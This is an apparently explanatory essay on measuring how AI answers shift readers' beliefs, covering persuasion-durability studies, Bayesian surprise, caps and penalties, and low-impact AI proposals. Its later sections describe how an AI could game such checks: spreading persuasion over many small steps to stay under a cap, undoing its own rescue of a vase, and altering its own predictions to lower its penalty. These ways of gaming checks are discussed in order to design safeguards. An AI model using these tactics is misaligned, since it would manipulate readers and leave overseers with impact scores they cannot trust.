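Changes in investors' beliefs did little to predict when they would trade. When they did trade, they tended to buy or sell in the direction their beliefs had moved. This suggests that many held a new belief for some time without acting on it, because they weren't paying attention or because trading had a cost. The link between beliefs and holdings was also stronger among investors who traded more often. Part of its apparent weakness may come from random errors in survey answers, which make any such relationship look weaker than it is.

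### How long the change lasts

A belief has to last until the reader can use it. The first prominent evidence on how long an AI's influence lasts was encouraging for anyone who wants to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

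Later studies found more fading. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues randomly assigned 1,297 parents to four groups. Two groups talked to a chatbot for at least three minutes about vaccinating their child against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated the child, and wrote long replies to one group and short replies to the other. A third group read government health information, and the fourth received no message.

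Immediately afterwards, parents in the first three groups reported stronger intentions to vaccinate than parents who received no message. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations for the chatbot with long replies, 0.33 for the one with short replies and 0.53 for the government information. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions, while the government information still had a modest one. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message.

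The last result is weak evidence that intentions don't lead to action, because the parents had been asked about vaccinating within 12 months, and 45 days may be too short to arrange an appointment. It is more telling that the chatbots' effect on intentions had already faded by then, because a conversation is unlikely to lead to a vaccination if the parent's new intention disappears before an appointment is available. Parents assigned to a chatbot were also more likely to drop out before the first measurement, but the researchers' adjustments for missing answers didn't change the immediate result.

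The longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared the AI with canvassers. In September 2026, they contacted the participants in all their experiments again. In the three experiments on policy attitudes, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

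Measured by belief shift, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Bayesian surprise would give a much smaller fraction, since it grows roughly with the square of a small change. If the ratings were probabilities, a reader who went from 50% to 62.9% would have a Bayesian surprise of 0.049 bits. If she later fell back to 51.9%, her surprise relative to the original 50% would be only 0.001 bits, about a fiftieth as much. A measurement taken as soon as someone finishes reading can therefore greatly overstate how far her belief will still be from where it started when she makes a decision months later.

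Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. But the charity could keep the money from the first donation, so an AI that persuades someone just before she acts can have a lasting effect even if her belief soon returns to where it started.

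It isn't clear why the conversations about conspiracy theories had such durable effects. It may have helped that the AI responded to each person's own reasons for believing the theory. People may also rarely encounter new arguments for a theory they have dropped, whereas they hear about government policy all the time, often from people who disagree with the AI. The follow-ups also came at different times, so some of the difference might disappear if researchers contacted the conspiracy believers after ten months.

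### Acting without a change in belief

Behaviour can also change when the measured belief doesn't. Suppose the homeowner asks an AI system how to prepare her kitchen floor for new tiles, and it tells her to sand off the old black adhesive. She does so without asking why. If the adhesive contains asbestos, she has filled the room with dangerous dust. But the instruction didn't change how likely she thought it was that the adhesive contained asbestos, so its Bayesian surprise on that question is zero.

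A defender of the measure can reply that the analyst chose the wrong question, because the homeowner did change her mind about the best way to prepare the floor. If she had thought four methods equally likely to be best and is now certain of one, the Bayesian surprise on that question is 2 bits. This reply works when she had considered the alternatives. It is less convincing if she had no view about methods and simply did what the system told her, since the analyst would have to invent a prior for her. Even if the score is right, an instruction to sand the adhesive and an instruction to leave it alone would both score 2 bits.

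The petition experiments provide the best evidence that this happens outside invented examples. All eight strategies made people significantly more likely to sign, but some had no significant effect on their support for the petition. Asking people to plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 percentage points. Leading them through a series of small commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, raised it by 20.6 points.

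A simple reminder can't explain the increase, because people who had discussed an unrelated topic also got the chance to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the pattern wasn't due to supporters' attitudes already being at the top of the scale, with no room to rise. But they measured support for the petition and the organization behind it. The AI may have changed other beliefs, such as whether a single signature makes any difference, so the result doesn't prove that people acted without any change in belief.

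Shopping is another case in which people might follow an AI without thinking. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 study of chatbots that promote products, one in five products was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When the chatbot did no more than list sponsored products first, 26.8% of participants chose one. Even when participants knew beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, more than half chose one of them.

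The participants could then keep the product or take cash. Those whom the chatbot had actively persuaded kept it as often as those it hadn't. The paper interprets this as a sign that the chatbot had convinced people that the products were good, rather than just steering them. So a change in what people buy does not show that their beliefs stayed the same.

### Beliefs kept for later

A measure of impact can reasonably count beliefs that nobody has acted on yet, because they may become useful later. A tenant who learns that old tile adhesive can contain asbestos has no use for the information while her landlord looks after the flat. But five years later she may buy an old house, or mention the risk to a friend who is about to sand his kitchen floor.

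How much this matters depends on how often decisions arise and how long beliefs last. Suppose 1,000 people learn about the adhesive, and 5% of them work on an old floor each year. If they never forgot it, they would remember it when working on 500 floors over ten years. If the number who remembered fell by the same proportion each month, leaving a seventh after ten months, they would remember it for only about 21 floors, most of them in the first year. That rate of decline comes from attitudes to policy, and people may remember a fact about a hazard for longer.

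Word of mouth could make up for some of the loss. If everyone who learned about the adhesive told an average of 0.5 other people, who passed it on at the same rate, the original 1,000 would become 2,000. Later listeners might also be more likely to use the information, since people tend to mention a hazard when someone is about to face it. But a fact can become less accurate each time someone repeats it.

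The experiments described here can't settle how important these delayed effects are. The second donation decision, after four and a half months, showed no detectable effect, but it was a single decision about £1. A better test would randomly assign people to receive an answer, then have some face a relevant choice on the same day and others after a month, six months or a year. The researchers would measure beliefs just before the choice in half of each group, to see whether being asked affected what people did. If unused beliefs matter, the answer should still affect choices at the later dates, and its effect should shrink at about the same rate as the change in belief.

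Researchers could also measure spread by surveying the friends and relatives of people who received the answer and comparing them with those of people who didn't. Records of purchases, vaccinations or building work would be better evidence of what participants did than their own accounts.

Such a study would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in a choice that about half of people make. Each group would be about as large as the whole DeepMind study, and the researchers would have to keep track of the participants for a year.

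## Using belief change to assess or limit an AI's answers

Researchers can report belief change when they evaluate an AI system, to show how strongly its answers affect readers. An operator can cap or penalise belief change to stop the system from influencing readers too much. A developer can reward it, on the view that a good answer teaches readers something. All three uses depend on the reader's beliefs before and after an answer, but researchers, operators and developers need them at different times.

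| Use | Who calculates the score, and when | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Report in an evaluation | Researchers, after people have read the answers | Those people's priors and posteriors |
| Cap on answers to real users | The AI system or a second program, before the answer goes out | The user's prior and a prediction of her posterior |
| Penalty or reward in training | The developer's training program, after each practice answer | Priors and posteriors for a huge number of answers, probably from simulated readers |

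Reporting belief change is the easiest use because researchers can question readers afterwards. Companies and governments already report changes in attitude, which are similar. Google's published model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a document describing the model, includes earlier results from Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation studies. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments with 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 people.

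### Taking the truth into account

An answer that raises the homeowner's belief that her tiles contain asbestos from 50% to 90% has a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits, whether or not they do. An evaluation that reported only this score could rate a system that convinces people of falsehoods as highly as one that informs them.

An evaluator who knows the truth can use a signed measure instead:

signed change = log2(posterior of the true state / prior of the true state)

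If the tiles contain asbestos, the answer scores log2(0.9 / 0.5), or +0.85 bits. If they don't, her probability for the truth has fallen from 50% to 10%, and the answer scores log2(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32 bits. Bayesian surprise is the average of these two scores, weighted by her posterior, so it is the score she would now expect the answer to get.

The actual average depends on how often the system is right. If it is right nine times in ten, readers who move from 50% to 90% gain an average of 0.53 bits. If it is right only six times in ten and they still move to 90%, they lose an average of 0.42 bits. They break even when the system is right about 73% of the time.

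Signed changes also add up over a conversation. The beliefs in between cancel out, so the total depends only on the reader's first and last beliefs. A reader who goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50% has a total change of zero, whatever the truth is.

The disadvantage is that someone must know the truth. Evaluators can choose questions with known answers, but a system that does well on those may do worse on the questions people really ask. An operator can't calculate the signed change for a homeowner who has just asked about her tiles, since nobody has tested them. For many political and moral questions, people disagree about whether there is a true state.

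### Many small steps

Suppose an operator caps the Bayesian surprise of each answer at 0.1 bits. The system can no longer raise the homeowner's probability from 50% to 90% in one answer, but it can do so in eight answers that each add five points. The first, from 50% to 55%, scores 0.007 bits, and the last, from 85% to 90%, scores 0.016. The eight scores total about 0.08 bits, so the answers would pass even if the operator applied the cap to the total.

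The total is low because the score for a small change is roughly proportional to its square. When a probability p changes by a small amount d, one state becomes more likely and the other less likely, and their contributions to the KL divergence almost cancel. What remains is approximately:

d² / (1.39 × p × (1 − p)) bits

Halving the size of each step cuts each step's score to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total falls by about half. Forty steps of one percentage point would move the homeowner's belief from 50% to 90% for a total of only 0.016 bits.

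The operator can fix this by measuring from her first prior to her latest posterior, which gives 0.53 bits however many steps she took. Each answer then uses up the amount it adds to that figure, 0.007 bits for the first step and 0.14 for the last. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a similar penalty for AI systems that act in the world. The penalty at each step is the change in the system's distance from a baseline, so the total depends only on where the system ends up. Adding up belief shifts would also work here, since eight steps of five points make 40 points.

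Measuring from a reader's first prior requires the operator to store that prior, perhaps for months, and to recognise the reader when she returns. It also gives a score of zero if her belief goes from 50% to 90% and back, even though she may have hired a contractor while it was at 90%.

### Penalties and useful answers

Correcting a confident mistake requires a large change in belief. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance that her tiles contain asbestos, but they do. The AI system shows her evidence that raises her probability to 95%. This answer has a Bayesian surprise of 6.0 bits and a signed change of +6.6 bits. If the system instead agreed with her and lowered her probability to 0.5%, the Bayesian surprise would be 0.002 bits and the signed change −1 bit. A penalty on Bayesian surprise would therefore favour the answer that reinforces her mistake.

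A cap has the same problem. Under a one-bit cap, a homeowner who starts at 50% can become certain, but one who starts at 1% can't go above about 28%, however good the evidence is. To stay under the cap, the system would have to withhold evidence or make its answer less convincing.

The designer of a penalty also has to decide how many points to subtract per bit. Suppose the system earns one point for an accurate answer and nothing for silence. With a penalty between about 0.17 and 1.9 points per bit, it would score highest by answering the homeowner who starts at 50% and saying nothing to the one who starts at 1%. With a smaller penalty, it would score highest by answering both, but the penalty would also do less to discourage harmful persuasion.

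*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), raises the same objection to penalties on an AI's physical effects. In its example, an AI controlling a chemical plant loses points for each kilogram of waste. The AI might choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the penalty per kilogram is the same for both kinds of waste.

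A better penalty would apply only to unwarranted changes in belief. If the evidence justified 95%, an answer that moved the homeowner from 1% to 95% would incur no penalty. But the operator or developer would need to know the warranted posterior for every answer.

A high score could also serve as a warning instead of a penalty. Arbital's *Low impact*, an online reference article, suggests using a measure of impact to decide which parts of an AI's plan its operators should check. Lindner and colleagues make a similar suggestion. A company could have people review the answers with the highest predicted belief change, and the reviewers could approve the one that corrects the homeowner's mistake. The company would still have to watch for series of answers that each change beliefs only a little, since none of them would trigger a review.

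### Rewards and sensational answers

Rewarding an AI for Bayesian surprise would encourage alarming answers. In the dam example, the AI would score highest by saying "yes" every time, for as long as people believed it. It could also earn points by repeatedly changing a reader's mind.

Rewarding surprise carries less of this risk in AutoDiscovery, the system that searches datasets for surprising findings, because it chooses which hypothesis to test but the data determine the result. A chatbot that writes its own answers isn't restricted in this way.

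Rewarding the signed change would be much safer, because it works like the logarithmic payment that makes honest reports earn the most. Suppose the system estimates a 90% chance that the tiles contain asbestos, and the homeowner starts at 50%. If it persuades her that the chance is p, its expected reward is:

0.9 × log2(p / 0.5) + 0.1 × log2((1 − p) / 0.5)

The expected reward is highest, at 0.53 bits, when p is 90%. If the system exaggerates and raises her belief to 99%, the expected reward drops to 0.32 bits, because the small chance of being wrong now carries a much larger penalty. The system also gains nothing by misleading her first and correcting her later, since the signed changes add up to the same total whatever she believed in between.

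But the developer can give this reward only in cases where they eventually learn the truth, and the reward doesn't depend on how the system persuades people. The system would earn as much for frightening the homeowner into the correct belief as for showing her the evidence.

### Predicting the reader's response

To apply a cap before sending an answer, a program must predict how the reader will respond to it. Suppose it predicts these results for a homeowner who starts at 50%:

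| Wording | Predicted posterior | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| "Your tiles may contain asbestos." | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| "Tiles of that age often contain asbestos." | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| "Treat them as asbestos until a laboratory has tested them." | 90% | 0.53 bits |

A system with a penalty would choose the first wording, but a company that sold asbestos removal could use the same predictions to choose the third. The program needs information about what this reader believes, how far she trusts the system and which phrases affect her, whether the purpose is to limit changes in her beliefs or to steer her towards a chosen one.

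It isn't clear how much such knowledge adds to an AI's influence. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which AI-written messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and another that found only small effects from personalisation. They suggest the results may differ partly because the studies defined personalisation differently.

An operator could reduce the risk by running the predictions in a separate program and hiding the results from the system that writes the answers. This would work less well in training, because a system repeatedly rewarded or penalized for changing beliefs can learn which wordings change them, even without access to the predictions.

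### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proposal to restrict Oracles to short answers, also worked on a more general limit. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want an AI to do its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. They give it the following goal:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the size of the penalty.

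To calculate R, the AI compares the probable future if it is on with the one if it had never started. Armstrong and Levinstein would make the second case a real possibility by sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then estimates the probabilities of different values for millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the most that turning the AI on changes the probability of any combination of these values. If a combination has a probability of 3% with the AI off and 10% with it on, R is at least 0.07.

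This measure resembles belief shift, but it compares two sets of predictions about the world and doesn't require anyone to change their mind. An answer that convinced a million people their floors were dangerous would count only if the AI predicted that it would affect the chosen variables, for example by increasing sales of new flooring.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing the two futures directly by KL divergence, but conclude that it won't work. The AI is on in one future, and the other gives that a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does. They suggest that a bounded Bregman divergence might work instead. Squared distance is one example, and it is also a valid measure of information in Frankel and Kamenica's sense.

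The Bayesian surprise of learning that the AI is on would fail as a measure of the AI's impact for the opposite reason. If an observer was already 99.9% sure that the start signal would get through, learning that it did would score at most 0.0014 bits, even if the AI was about to transform the world, because her prior already took almost all of the AI's expected effects into account.

An AI that answers questions raises a further difficulty, because its answers are supposed to have an effect. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the message from the penalty by having the AI compare its own future with one in which a random generator happened to send the same message. This would discourage the AI from doing anything besides sending the message, but they acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous.

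Another suggestion is to have a person or a simple chatbot ready to answer if the AI is off. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if it is off. The AI aims for a future like the one in which the random choice happened to beat all the other shares. It makes that result much more likely, but has no reason to change the world in other ways.

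Critics have found problems with this approach:

- An AI that cured cancer could reduce its measured impact by killing enough people to keep the death rate constant. Arbital gives this example and reports that other researchers "mostly shot down" Armstrong's early suggestions.
- The penalty doesn't separate good effects from bad ones, as in the example of the chemical plant. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless think that comparing probabilities is promising, because it averages over chance events such as changes in the weather. In 2021 they knew of no working version.
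- The AI calculates its own penalty, so it could lower the penalty by changing its predictions instead of its behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this concern themselves, and Naiff and Goel consider it as important as the problem of defining impact.

A cap on belief change would also have this last problem if the system itself predicted its readers' reactions. An operator could check the predictions by asking a sample of readers what they believe after reading the answers.

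### What to compare the reader's beliefs with

Any measure of impact needs a baseline, and an unsuitable one can encourage harmful behaviour. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in small simulated worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Some penalties that compared the world with its starting state led the AI to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world by eating it.

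In another simulation, the AI earned points for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. When the penalty compared the world with what would have happened without the AI, the AI often collected its points and then put the vase back so that it would break. Neither problem occurred when the penalty compared the world only with what would have happened if the AI had skipped its latest action.

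These baselines have close equivalents for beliefs.

| Baseline for the reader's current belief | Behaviour it could encourage |
|---|---|
| Her belief at the start | Discouraging her from having the tiles tested, because the result would change her mind |
| What she would believe if the system had never answered | Answering her question, then talking her out of the answer |
| What she would believe without the latest answer | Changing her mind in many small steps, if the score is Bayesian surprise |

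The baseline that worked best in the simulations is therefore the one that allows small steps to accumulate. It also discourages corrections. If the system wrongly raises the homeowner's belief from 50% to 90%, returning it to 50% adds another 0.74 bits to the score. Lindner and colleagues argue that undoing an earlier effect can be good or bad, and that none of the usual baselines permits only the good kind.

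### Comparing with an ordinary search

For someone who would have looked up the answer anyway, a natural baseline is what she would have believed after using a search engine. Suppose a search would have taken the homeowner from 50% to 85%, and the AI takes her to 90%. The AI's answer scores 0.53 bits relative to her prior, but only 0.02 bits relative to what she would have believed after the search.

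Using this baseline also captures the effect of omissions. If a search would have taken her to 90% but the AI's vague answer leaves her at 50%, her Bayesian surprise is zero, but the divergence from what she would have believed after searching is 0.74 bits.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four political topics, 584 with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 with a search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale, including statements about the two topics they hadn't researched.

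Doing research increased agreement with true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 in the statistical model's units. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, says knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups.

The experiment found no sign that chatbots inform people less well than search, but it doesn't establish that the two are equivalent. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the interval for the difference extends well beyond that range in both directions. The true difference could be as large as half the effect of doing research.

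The comparison is more useful for interpreting another result, that people who researched a topic moved towards progressive views on it. People who used a search engine moved about as far as those who used a chatbot, so political bias in the chatbots was probably not the cause. If the study had only included chatbot users, the shift might have been attributed to such bias.

In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to belief in true and false statements. AISI notes that the work covered one country, one election, a few models and short sessions, and that newer models may behave differently.

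Experiments like these can only compare groups, because nobody can observe what someone who used a chat would have believed after a search instead. Similar group averages can hide large effects on individuals.

A search baseline can also hide an influence that several AI systems share. Arbital describes two AIs that are each ready to do a task if the other doesn't. Each appears to have almost no impact, because the result would have been the same without it. If a chatbot and the AI-written summary on a search page both told homeowners that dangerous tiles were safe, each would score zero when compared with the other.
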